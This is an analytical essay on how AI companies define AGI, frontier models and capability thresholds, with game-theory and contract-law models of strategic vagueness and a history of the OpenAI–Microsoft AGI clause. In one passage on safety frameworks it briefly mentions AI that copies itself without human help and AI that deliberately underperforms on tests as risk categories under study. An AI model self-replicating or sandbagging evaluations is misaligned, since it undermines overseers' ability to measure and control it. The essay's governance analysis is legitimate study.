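# Strategic ambiguity in how AI companies define AGI, frontier models and critical capabilities

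## What milestone definitions are and how they can be loose

A milestone definition is the wording that determines when an AI system counts as having reached a named stage of development. The best-known stage is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. AI companies raise money on the prospect of reaching such stages, and they promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain levels. OpenAI also wrote AGI into its contract with Microsoft. Yet the wording is often loose. Two careful people with the same evidence could disagree about whether a system has reached a stage, or the company may be the only one able to tell.

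OpenAI has worked with two definitions of AGI at the same time. Its Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". An unpublished 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly added a financial condition, under which AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes that wording from the news site The Information. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the agreement required the profit figure in addition to a work test much like the Charter's. A system could therefore be AGI under the Charter but not under the contract as reported. This would happen if the system outperformed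 people at most paid work, but rivals sold something just as good so cheaply that nobody earned much from it. Microsoft would then have kept its rights to OpenAI's technology.

### The terms and where they come from

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. When OpenAI and Microsoft revised their partnership in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) described itself as Microsoft's "frontier model partner", a phrase that sets no numerical threshold. Some laws do set one, such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which applies the term to models trained using more than 10^26 operations.

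The computation used to train a model is usually counted in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a seventeenth of California's threshold. A developer can calculate this figure before training starts, but no one can determine from it what the model will be able to do.

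A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Companies define these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published documents on how they assess and manage severe risks from their models. A framework typically lists dangerous areas, such as biological weapons and hacking, and sets levels of ability in each, with safeguards tied to the levels. Anthropic, which develops Claude, released its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI released its own that December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, the framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

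"Frontier model" and "capability threshold" are terms of the 2020s, but "AGI" is older than the companies that made it famous. The earliest known use is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind. Few AI researchers seem to have noticed. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel was co-editing a book with the working title "Real AI" and asked friends for something less controversial. Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The name suited researchers who thought their field had shrunk to single tasks such as chess, as the computer scientist Melanie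 Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Legg went on to found DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and others, and a profile carried by SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, describes Hassabis announcing AGI as his subject to a San Francisco audience in August 2010. OpenAI took up the term later in the decade. In the view of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, companies first used it as shorthand for machine intelligence that would rival human intelligence and later made it central to their marketing. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how the meaning narrowed from any task a person can do, including car repair, to tasks done at a computer, and then to most of the economically valuable ones among those.

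### What a milestone is for

Companies use milestones for four purposes, and advertising requires the least precise definition. In May 2024 OpenAI presented its next model as a step on the "path to AGI", and the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that the term was little more than "a very good marketing slogan". A milestone used only as a slogan doesn't need a test for whether it has been reached, because reaching it doesn't require anyone to do anything in particular.

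Under the October 2025 terms of Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and the companies' revenue sharing both ran until AGI. That made AGI a trigger, meaning a milestone with a consequence attached. Willison remarks that an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs a more concrete definition than the Charter's.

Capability thresholds are triggers too, but for safety measures. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that a new model had critical cyber capabilities. It had rated its previous models High. In this kind of cannot-rule-out decision, the company treats the model as over the threshold because the evidence does not show that it is under it.

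Finally, milestone definitions set legal scope by determining which developers have duties under a law. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. A developer whose models fall outside a law's definition of "frontier" does not need to write such a document for that law.

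One term can serve several of these purposes. AGI was a slogan and a contractual trigger during the same years, so a reader who sees it in a press release cannot tell which definition applies.

### Five kinds of looseness

Vagueness, which people complain about, is only one of the problems these terms can have. It helps to distinguish five, because fixing one may not fix the others.

A phrase is truly ambiguous when it has two or more separate readings. "Economically valuable work" in the Charter could mean everything people get paid for, including plumbing and nursing, or only what can be done at a computer. METR's *AGI*, a short survey of definitions by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, settles on something close to the narrow reading, the vast majority of "non-physical work". A system that can only operate a computer could easily pass on the narrow reading and fail on the wide one.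 OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, on its website, added a further reading by defining AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", a definition that doesn't mention work or autonomy.

Even if OpenAI picked one reading of its definition and stuck to it, the definition would still be vague, meaning that it would have borderline cases. A system might draft contracts better than most lawyers at a hundredth of the price, but invent a legal precedent in one draft out of three hundred. Measuring that error rate more precisely would not settle whether the system outperforms lawyers, because someone would still have to decide how much such errors count. *Ambiguity in Organization Theory* (Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara, 2023) draws a similar distinction between uncertainty, which more facts can reduce, and ambiguity in a broad sense, where the meaning itself is unclear. Unlike the phrase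 "most economically valuable work", a cannot-rule-out decision is at least partly a matter of uncertainty, because better tests might settle it.

Capability thresholds draw the same complaint. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the framework, calls the High threshold for hacking "pretty vague". It also objects that the threshold depends on "automating" cyber operations, when AI might make human hackers far more effective well before it automates anything. This second objection is about where the threshold is set, so it would still apply if OpenAI defined the threshold precisely.

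Sometimes a company names a milestone without defining it. Anthropic's original framework sorted models by AI Safety Level, or ASL. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an unofficial summary, describes the framework's rules as if-then commitments, under which a model that passes a certain capability threshold must have certain safeguards in place. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but put off defining ASL-4 and above because it considered those levels too far from the systems of 2023. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's framework similarly names "research categories", including AI that copies itself without human help and AI that deliberately underperforms on tests, for which the company was still developing threat models and assessment tools. A missing definition is the easiest kind of looseness to admit to and may well be the most honest, since a made-up definition of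 ASL-4 in 2023 could have been worse than none. But no model can trigger a threshold until someone finishes defining it.

With reserved judgment, the definition may be clear, but the company alone decides whether a system has met it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are adequate and makes recommendations, and The Decoder notes that management makes the final decision. In its Charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. It gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition. That threshold is precise, but OpenAI named nobody to estimate the odds.

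Last, a company may keep the freedom to revise its definition on its own, in which case even a clear definition binds it only until the next version. The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) says that OpenAI announced it might change its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists at least four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and version 3.0 took effect in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a voluntary framework and attributes the rewrite to what it had learned in more than two years of using it, which is a fair reason to revise. Dated versions also let outsiders see what changed, which they could not do if the company quietly edited a web page.

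A definition in a contract is harder to change because both sides have to agree, but this protects only those two sides. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said their contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. Two months later, they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to be the end of the AGI clause.

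### Who decides

The five kinds of looseness can occur together in a single threshold. When they do, it is often a mistake to start with the wording, even though that is the part everyone can see.

A company could set a precise threshold under which a model counts as dangerous if it breaks into at least eight of ten specified computer networks within a day. Suppose the company also builds the networks, runs the test, chooses how hard to push the model, and publishes only one sentence with the result. If it reports seven, an outsider cannot tell whether the model fell short or the testers gave it poor tools. The Charter's phrase is vague, but it could be given to a panel of experts whom the company cannot dismiss, who have access to the model and must publish their reasons. The experts would argue about "most", and another panel might reach a different conclusion, but the company would no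 longer control the answer, and readers could see where the reasoning is weak. If a lot of money depends on the result, the vague phrase with outside judges is the better safeguard.

Precision helps outsiders who can repeat the test. If the ten networks were public and the model were on sale, anyone could check the claim of seven. But safety triggers matter most before release, when outsiders usually have neither the model nor the test.

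An outside judge also needs the right powers. Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI could no longer declare AGI unchecked, and an independent expert panel would have to verify its declaration. The panel could stop OpenAI from declaring too early, which was the risk to Microsoft, but the published terms gave it no power to act if OpenAI declared late or never. The panel's independence also depends on how its members are chosen, and OpenAI did not disclose in the announcement who would choose them.

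### Strategic ambiguity

One possible explanation for the loose wording is strategic ambiguity, the intentional use of ambiguity to serve an organisation's goals. In a 1984 paper in the journal *Communication Monographs*, Eric Eisenberg attacked the assumption that organisations should be judged by how clearly they communicate. People in organisations have several goals at once, often conflicting ones, and Eisenberg argued that a message open to more than one interpretation can serve them better than a plain one. Cappellaro and colleagues credit him with the first use of "strategic ambiguity" in this sense.

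Eisenberg gave strategic ambiguity three purposes. The first is "unified diversity", in which people who disagree about details can still agree on something more abstract. A researcher and an investor, for example, can both work towards AGI while picturing quite different machines. The second is to make change easier, because members of an organisation keep a sense of continuity while its goals shift. The third is to preserve privileged positions. A speaker who has been vague can later disown an interpretation that has become awkward and leave the listener responsible for the misreading. Only the third purpose sounds sinister, and Eisenberg did not mean the term as an accusation.

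He also argued that ambiguity arises from the relationship between a speaker, a message and an audience, not from the text alone, so detailed and specific language can produce it as easily as a slogan. A long safety framework full of technical terms may leave readers no surer of what the company will do than one sentence in a charter would.

When a company is accused of strategic ambiguity, the term has to mean more narrowly that the company left its wording open because this served its interests, rather than because nobody knew how to make it precise. The text will look the same in both cases, and motives can change even if the wording doesn't. Eisenberg allowed that ambiguity might arise inadvertently and be put to use later. Cappellaro and colleagues cite a later study of "total quality management", a business fashion that spread worldwide partly because it meant so many things, with little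 collective intention behind it. The same could have happened with AGI. OpenAI adopted a word that researchers had already left loose, and only afterwards signed a contract that depended on it.

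## Why a company might prefer a loose definition

A company that inherits a loose definition still has to decide whether to tighten it. Economists and contract lawyers have studied several situations in which a speaker cannot improve on loose wording or prefers not to. Their models concern advisers, job applicants and merging companies, so applying them to AI milestones requires some adaptation.

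*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a theoretical paper, divides most work on strategic communication into two families. In one, listeners can verify whatever the speaker tells them, so the speaker may withhold facts but cannot lie. In the other, which economists call cheap talk, the speaker can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. AI companies make both kinds of statement. Anyone can rerun a benchmark on a publicly available model, but a remark that an unreleased system is close to AGI is cheap talk.

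### Claims that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed cheap talk between a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act without knowing it. Suppose an AI company knows how capable its unreleased model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an investor has to decide how much money to commit. The investor regards every value on the scale as equally likely and wants the commitment to match the truth. The company wants it to be higher by a fixed amount b, the bias. If θ is the true capability and a is the level the investor acts on, their losses are:

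investor's loss = (a − θ)²

company's loss = (a − θ − b)²

With a bias of 0.05, a company whose model is at 0.50 most wants the investor to act as if the model were at 0.55.

The company cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the investor took figures at face value, the company would report 0.55. If the investor saw through this and subtracted 0.05, the company would have to report 0.60 to get what it wanted, and so on. The company can credibly report only which of a small number of ranges its model falls in, and the investor acts on the midpoint of that range. For this to be stable, a company whose model is on a boundary must be indifferent between claiming the range below and the range above. Otherwise, companies near the boundary would misreport.

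Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a lecture for MIT students, turns that condition into a formula for the boundaries, or cut points, t₁, t₂ and so on:

tₙ₊₁ = 2tₙ − tₙ₋₁ + 4b

Each range is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest range has width t₁, then N ranges have a total width of N·t₁ + 2N(N−1)b. That total must equal 1, and t₁ must be positive, so N ranges are possible only if

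2N(N−1)b < 1

The largest N that satisfies this is the greatest number of distinct messages the company can credibly send. With b = 0.05, three ranges give 0.6, which is below 1, but four give 1.2, which is too high. So N = 3, the cut points are 0.133 and 0.467, and the investor acts on 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. A company at the upper cut point, 0.467, wants the investor to act on 0.517. That is 0.217 away from both 0.3 and 0.733, so the company has no reason to prefer either claim. If the bias doubles to 0.1, only two messages remain, with a cut at 0.3. At b = 0.25, even two ranges fail, since 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.25 is exactly 1, and the company can convey nothing.

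The top range is the widest. With three messages, the strongest claim covers everything from 0.467 up, more than half the scale, while the weakest covers about an eighth. If capability claims work like this, a listener learns much less from a company that calls its model extremely powerful than from one that admits its model is poor.

The ranges describe what a listener can infer, which may be much less precise than the company's wording. A company could announce that its model scores 0.83 on an internal test, and a sensible investor would conclude only that the score is somewhere above 0.467. This fits Eisenberg's point that detailed language can be as ambiguous as a slogan.

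In this model, the company doesn't gain from the coarseness. With three messages, the investor's average squared error is about 0.016, against 0.083 with no information. The company's average loss is always the investor's plus b², so before it knows how its AI model has turned out, it too would prefer to be able to speak precisely. The coarseness arises because the company has an interest in the answer. Cheap talk is therefore an awkward basis for accusing anyone of strategic ambiguity, but it does explain why urging companies to be more specific may achieve little; letting someone else run the test would achieve more.

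In the standard case, capability varies continuously, so the company can always misreport it slightly. Wolitzky notes that honest reporting can survive when there are only a few possible states and the bias is small. If the only levels were 0, ¼, ½ and ¾, a company would gain by claiming the next level up only if its bias exceeded ⅛. This supports the use of only a few capability levels in safety frameworks, though a developer would still be tempted to claim that a model just below a threshold had reached it.

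The standard case also assumes that the company wants investors to believe only slightly more than the truth. A company that wants as much money as possible, however good its model is, cannot credibly say anything on a single scale, but it may still be able to make comparisons. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, a seller with two products tells the buyer which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from a half to two thirds. The buyer can believe this because the seller doesn't mind which product is sold. By the same logic, a lab that nobody trusts on overall capability could credibly say that its model is better at programming than at translation. It would have more trouble comparing programming with biological weapons, because investors would no longer be the only audience.

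### One statement, two audiences

An AI company would like to tell investors that its model is powerful and tell regulators that it is not yet dangerous. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyzes the simplest version of this kind of problem, with two possible states of the world and two listeners who each choose between two actions. In an AI version, the model is either powerful or ordinary. If it is powerful, investors should fund it and regulators should restrict it. If it is ordinary, neither should act.

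The payoffs in the table are invented. Each figure is what the company gains or loses when an audience acts on the correct belief instead of the wrong one.

| True state | Investors act correctly | Regulators act correctly | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Ordinary | −1 | +3 | +2 |

The company can speak credibly to one audience in private only if neither figure in that audience's column is negative, and each column has a negative figure. Whatever the truth, the company would tell investors that the model is powerful and regulators that it is ordinary, so neither would have reason to listen. In public it has to say the same thing to both, so its incentive to be truthful depends on the sum of each row. Both sums are positive, so the company tells the truth. Exaggerating, for example, would gain it 1 from investors but lose it 3 to needless regulation. Farrell and Gibbons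 call this "mutual discipline". Their own example is a firm that wants a high rating from bond raters and low wage demands from its union.

If the regulators are weak, the +3 falls to +0.5 and the bottom row adds up to −0.5. The company then exaggerates, and investors learn nothing from its public statements either. In this model, investors benefit from a regulator with real powers even if they don't care about safety.

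A second audience can also prevent honest communication with the first. A company might speak frankly to a government testing body in private, because a wrong assessment would hurt them both, but not with investors listening. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. They think treaty talks, one of their examples, could lose all real content if every negotiating statement were public.

So far the company can be honest in public, but it might not want to be. Suppose investors will fund a model if they think there is at least a 20% chance that it is powerful, regulators will restrict it only if they think the chance is above 60%, and both start out at 40%. If the company reveals nothing, investors fund the model and regulators don't restrict it. A company with a powerful model then gets a payoff of 5 instead of the 3 it would get by being honest, and a company with an ordinary model gets 3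 instead of 2. The company does best by "remaining inscrutable", a phrase Farrell and Gibbons use for a boss who keeps two rivals for one promotion guessing.

This is much closer to strategic ambiguity than the investor example, because the company could speak clearly and be believed but prefers to be vague. If the milestone is loosely defined, investors can read "on the path to AGI" as a promise of returns while regulators read it as an admission that AGI has not arrived. But the advantage depends on what each audience does when in doubt. A vague company would lose out if regulators restricted models until someone showed them to be safe, or if investors kept their money until someone showed them a working product.

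Laboratory evidence gives the theory some support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov ran an experiment with one sender and several receivers and found clear evidence that adding an audience changes communication between the sender and a receiver. Unlike most readers of a press release, however, the subjects knew the rules of the game, and they played for modest stakes.

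A declaration that has consequences of its own is not cheap talk. Farrell and Gibbons illustrate this with the inflation of the 1970s, when many American firms kept an accounting convention that showed higher profits and so raised their taxes. One explanation is that they accepted the higher taxes because they wanted to show investors higher profits. Declaring AGI under a contract that attaches a penalty or reward to the declaration, as OpenAI's contract with Microsoft did, is closer to filing those accounts than to claiming AGI in an interview.

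### When listeners can verify the facts

Some claims about AI can be checked. If a company lets an auditor confirm a test score before publication, it can withhold the score but not falsify it. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why withholding this kind of verifiable information should fail.

Smith explains the reasoning with students' grades in *Voluntary Disclosure; Product Markets*, a set of Stanford lecture slides. Grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and at first only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. Employers then assume that any student who doesn't has the average of the rest, 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing their grades. Once they do, employers assume an average of 2.45 for those who remain, and the students above that reveal theirs too. This continues until only the very worst students have nothing to gain by revealing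 their grades. By the same reasoning, if an AI company has a verified safety score but doesn't publish it, outsiders should assume the score is about as bad as it could be.

Companies do keep scores to themselves, so something must interrupt the unravelling. Publishing may itself harm a company, for instance because a detailed test report would help competitors. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the harm from publishing equals c on the same scale, a company publishes only a score above 2c. When c is 0.1, the lowest fifth of scores stay hidden.

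Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold news that would help no competitor. In Dye's model, as Smith sets it out, there is a probability p that the company has no result to report, and it cannot prove this. Outsiders who meet silence cannot tell a company with bad news from one that never ran the test. Let μ be the average score, f(t) the density of scores and F(T) the share of scores below T. The company publishes anything above a threshold T, at which the score exactly equals what outsiders infer from silence:

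T = [pμ + (1−p) ∫ t·f(t) dt] / [p + (1−p)F(T)], integrating from the lowest score up to T

For scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, this simplifies to T = √p / (1 + √p). If a quarter of companies have no result, T is one third, so companies conceal the worst third of results. Half of the companies that stay silent then have no result to report. Even if only 1% have no result, companies conceal the worst 9% of results.

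A loose definition has the same effect as a high p. If a safety framework names an exact test for a dangerous capability, outsiders know that the company must have a result, and they can ask for it. If the framework only commits the company to assessing whether a model gives "meaningful" help to an attacker, outsiders don't know what the company has measured, or whether any single number would show how much the model helps. Requiring companies to list the tests they ran, even without the scores, would remove much of this protection from scrutiny.

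Dye's exception may be narrower than it looks, because he treats the lack of a result as a matter of chance. Escudé (2023) models a sender who secretly decides how much to find out and can misreport only to a limited extent. In that model, the receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered. This offers only limited reassurance about safety testing, because a company may have done too little testing to discover much.

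A high capability score is good news for investors but may alarm regulators. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news makes another party more likely to do something that harms the firm. In some of the model's equilibria, the firm publishes only middling results. A developer in that position would hide both the test on which its AI system did worst and the test on which it looked dangerous.

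All these models predict too much silence. Smith points out that managers often disclose bad news about earnings, more often than the theory can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit. An AI company that publishes an unflattering result may have the same motives.

### Vague terms in contracts

When a definition is part of a contract, a court may have to interpret it. In *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, Scott and Triantis (2006) compare a promise to deliver a widget weighing ten pounds with a promise to deliver one of "merchantable quality". The parties have to do more work to agree on the weight, but a court can check it easily. With "merchantable quality", they sign sooner, but a court may later have to decide which facts about the widget count. The vague term moves costs from drafting to litigation, and the parties may never incur them,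 because they might settle or the question might not come up.

In the simplest model, a vague term is cheaper than a precise one if D > q × L, where D is the extra cost of drafting the precise term, q is the chance of a dispute and L is the extra cost of fighting over the vague one. If a precise definition of AGI would cost $1 million to negotiate and there is a 2% chance of a dispute costing an extra $20 million, the parties save money by leaving the term vague. If the chance is 10%, the precise definition is cheaper. Two companies that care only about total cost should therefore tighten the wording as the milestone approaches and a dispute becomes more likely.

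Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, doubt that drafting costs fully explain vague contract terms. They study "material adverse change" clauses, which let a buyer abandon a takeover if the target's business deteriorates before the deal closes. Sophisticated parties leave these clauses vague in deals worth billions, although a threshold in earnings or share price would be easy to write. The $2.65 billion purchase of Goodman Global was unusual in requiring at least $255 million in a standard measure of earnings. Parties that leave these clauses vague still specify exactly what someone must pay if the deal collapses. An AI contract is similar if it specifies what happens once AGI is reached but barely defines AGI.

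Choi and Triantis review several explanations for vague contract terms. A party that asks for precision may reveal that it expects trouble, just as a lab that proposed an exact test for AGI might reveal that it expected to pass soon. Each side can interpret a vague clause the way it hopes, which helps to get the deal signed, and some of the advisers are paid only if it is. Another explanation is that vague terms give both sides more bargaining power later, but Choi and Triantis find this argument confused, since a clause cannot strengthen both sides against each other.

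Their own explanation is that expensive litigation can screen out bad claims. Suppose a seller stands to gain $100 million by forcing the buyer to complete the deal, a trial would cost the seller $40 million, and the court reaches the right answer 70% of the time. A seller whose business is sound expects to win $70 million and sues. A seller whose business has collapsed expects only $30 million and gives up. Both would sue if trials were free, so the cost keeps the bad claim out of court even though the court is wrong 30% of the time.

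This defence of vagueness only works if someone has enough at stake to take a dispute to court. A voluntary safety framework usually has no contracting partner. The company that wrote it saves the drafting cost and may never face a dispute, so it lacks the usual reasons to make a term more precise.

Companies also have a reason to leave out terms that would be easy to verify. Bernheim and Whinston (1998) argue in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* that when a court cannot verify some of what one side does, it is often best to leave other parts of the contract open too. An investor such as Microsoft would struggle to prove that a lab had held back its best ideas, but if the investor's own obligations are partly discretionary, it can respond by being less generous.

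*Strategic Incomplete Contracts* (Erkal, Wu and Roe, 2014) tested this with buyers and sellers in a laboratory. When a computer could enforce any level of quality, 81% of trades used complete contracts. When it could enforce only some levels, and each pair had an 80% chance of trading again after every round, about 65% of trades used contracts that left out even terms the computer could have enforced for free. With a 50% chance of trading again, most went back to complete contracts.

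Sanga, in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, found a similar pattern in the employment contracts of large American technology companies. The contracts gave employers discretion over severance pay in California, where promises not to join a competitor are unenforceable, but not in places where such promises could be enforced. The looseness is deliberate, but neither side is necessarily deceiving the other. In laboratory experiments, such arrangements worked only while both sides expected to keep dealing with each other.

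Lawyers treat deliberate vagueness as a normal drafting technique. *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language* (Thomas, 2023) begins with whether a vague term would give the drafter a material strategic advantage. If it would, the drafter should use the term and need not ask anything else.

### The innocent explanation

The rival explanation is that nobody yet knows how to write a good definition. The concept is immature and the tests are poor, so a careful company would use a loose definition even if it gained nothing from it. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2023 for leaving its higher safety levels undefined.

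Good drafting practice supports this view. Scott and Triantis argue that parties should fix a measure in advance when its accuracy won't depend much on how the future turns out, and leave the choice to later judgment when it will. A measure of AGI is clearly in the second group. If someone had defined AGI in 2018 as passing a particular exam, a system might have met the definition while being unable to do most jobs. Thomas also recommends vague wording, with precise illustrations, where a precise term would contain serious errors or be easy to circumvent.

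Test scores are also noisy. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards at a score of 70, and the test has a standard error of 10 points. A model whose true score is 60 will reach 70 about one time in six. Near the threshold, whether the safeguards apply depends partly on chance, even though the rule looks exact. The developer could reduce the noise by running more tests, but that would not help if the test measured the wrong thing.

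However, weak measurement doesn't rule out a strategic motive for vagueness. Erkal and colleagues found deliberately open contracts where enforcement was imperfect, and in Dye's model silence benefits a company only because outsiders are unsure what it has measured. The poor tests that make an honest company vague also let a calculating one be vague on purpose. A company's benefiting from vague wording doesn't prove that it chose the wording for that reason, since it might have been just as vague without the benefit.

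### Predictions that separate the two

If vagueness is strategic, definitions should become less precise as the stakes rise. More money or heavier regulation widens the gap between what a company wants others to believe and what is true, and in Crawford and Sobel's model a larger bias leaves fewer credible messages. An honest company with more at stake would work harder on its definitions and tests, so its wording should become more precise. A fair way to check is to follow one term over time, or to compare two equally novel terms when only one of them has consequences. Comparing low capability levels with high ones would not work, because the highest levels have the gravest consequences and are also the least understood.

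If a company defines AGI much more precisely in private contracts than in public, uncertainty about what AGI is cannot fully explain its loose public definition. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly included a profit condition that was more precise than OpenAI's public definition. But two parties to a contract may accept a crude proxy to settle who gets paid, without believing that it captures the concept, so a more precise private definition is stronger evidence when it describes abilities.

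The timing of a revision is harder to interpret. A calculating company would revise a definition just before it binds, but an honest one might too, because it learns most about a threshold when a model comes close to it. The drafting-cost argument also predicts a rewrite at that point. The direction of the change helps to distinguish these motives. A company that has learned more, or that now expects a dispute, should move towards precision and should sometimes make the threshold stricter. If the revisions nearly always loosen the term that was about to apply, and the company cites no new evidence, an innocent explanation becomes hard to believe.

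Companies may also use a term more freely once it has no contractual consequences. While declaring AGI can end a licence or a stream of payments, a company has reason to use the word carefully, and that reason disappears when the clause is removed. If the company isn't being strategic, its use of the term should depend on what its systems can do, whatever the contract says. Capabilities also improve over time, so a jump in AGI claims after the clause is removed is weak evidence of strategy unless competitors without a similar contract made no such jump.

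Finally, a company that uses vagueness for its own benefit can be expected to interpret unclear evidence in its own favour, while an honest one should sometimes decide against itself, for example by adopting stricter safeguards because it cannot rule out that a model has a dangerous capability. But announcing that a model may be dangerous also advertises that it is powerful, so such a decision is good evidence of honesty only if it hurts the company's business, for example by delaying a release or turning customers away.

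## AGI as a trigger in OpenAI's contracts and governance

OpenAI made two sets of commitments depend on AGI. In its 2018 Charter, it promised to treat rivals differently once AGI was near, and from 2019 its agreements with Microsoft limited what Microsoft could use once AGI had arrived. OpenAI wrote the Charter alone and can abandon it without anyone's consent, whereas the agreements needed the consent of Microsoft, which had billions of dollars at stake in them. Comparing the two shows how the treatment of the same loose term changes when another party has a stake in its meaning.

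### The Charter and the board

The Charter's promise to assist a rival depends on more than the rival's odds of building AGI. The rival must also be "value-aligned" and safety-conscious, and OpenAI need not help if it thinks it is level with its rivals or ahead of them, however near AGI may be. The details were left to "case-by-case agreements", so a rival that believed it qualified would have nothing to enforce. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* nevertheless lists the promise, along with a cap on shareholder returns, among the governance arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

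Fortune (2024) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the board of its nonprofit parent would determine when the company had "attained AGI", and that such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Most of the directors at the time had no financial stake in the company. That makes a vague definition easier to defend, because the protection comes from the people applying it.

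In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, then reinstated him within a week under a new set of directors. Microsoft stood to lose more than anyone from a declaration of AGI, and it helped choose the people who could make one. Text messages that GeekWire found in court filings show Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, rejecting possible directors while Altman negotiated his return. Scott wrote "Strong strong no" about one of them. The messages GeekWire describes don't mention AGI, and a large investor has plenty of other reasons to care who runs a company in crisis.

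### 2019: a licence for "pre-AGI" technology

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", according to Willison. The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in a lawsuit. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a repost from The Verge, the 36-page agreement repeats the Charter's definition of AGI almost word for word, but refers to "a highly autonomous system" where the Charter has "systems".

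The change may have been a drafting accident, but it could matter. A collection of specialised programs, such as one for law and another for accounting, might together satisfy the Charter, while the contract seems to require a single system that does most of the work.

Under these terms, only OpenAI's board could declare AGI. Microsoft could contest a declaration only by suing. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable". By declaring AGI, OpenAI would have denied Microsoft access to its most valuable system. Sources seem to differ on whether Microsoft would also have lost its existing licences. According to OpenAI, the licence excluded the AGI system, which suggests that Microsoft would have kept access to everything built before it. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing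 It Matters* describes the existing licences as ending altogether.

Microsoft's internal emails help explain why it signed anyway. Harry Shum, who led its AI research, had visited OpenAI and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". By June 2019, Scott was "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google. Amy Hood, the finance chief, expected most of the revenue to come from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which OpenAI would pay to use. For Microsoft, the clause meant giving up a machine that might never exist in exchange for technology and cloud revenue it wanted immediately. OpenAI got the money for computing power and could still tell its supporters that no investor would own AGI.

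A dispute was so unlikely that neither side had much reason to draft a better definition, as the drafting-cost argument predicts. But that argument doesn't explain why they left out an independent judge, since adding one would have taken little drafting. Without one, the decision stayed with OpenAI's board.

### 2023: the $100 billion definition

Microsoft committed another $10 billion in January 2023, bringing its total to $13 billion. The profit condition in that year's agreement was $100 billion because that was the most the earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive under the cap on their returns.

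In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion investment, according to a memo shown at trial and reported by GeekWire. This suggests that most of the $100 billion may have been Microsoft's. If so, the new condition meant roughly that OpenAI couldn't cut Microsoft off until OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay Microsoft in full. That is a reasonable condition for ending an investor's rights, but it has little to do with how intelligent the technology is.

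The condition is also less precise than its dollar figure makes it look. The Information reported that the systems only needed the "ability to generate" the profit, so someone would have to forecast it. OpenAI's revenue was $2 billion in 2023 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Even if all of the 2025 revenue had been profit, reaching $100 billion at that rate would have taken about five years. Anyone declaring AGI in 2025 would have needed assumptions about prices, costs and competitors, and Microsoft could have disputed any of them.

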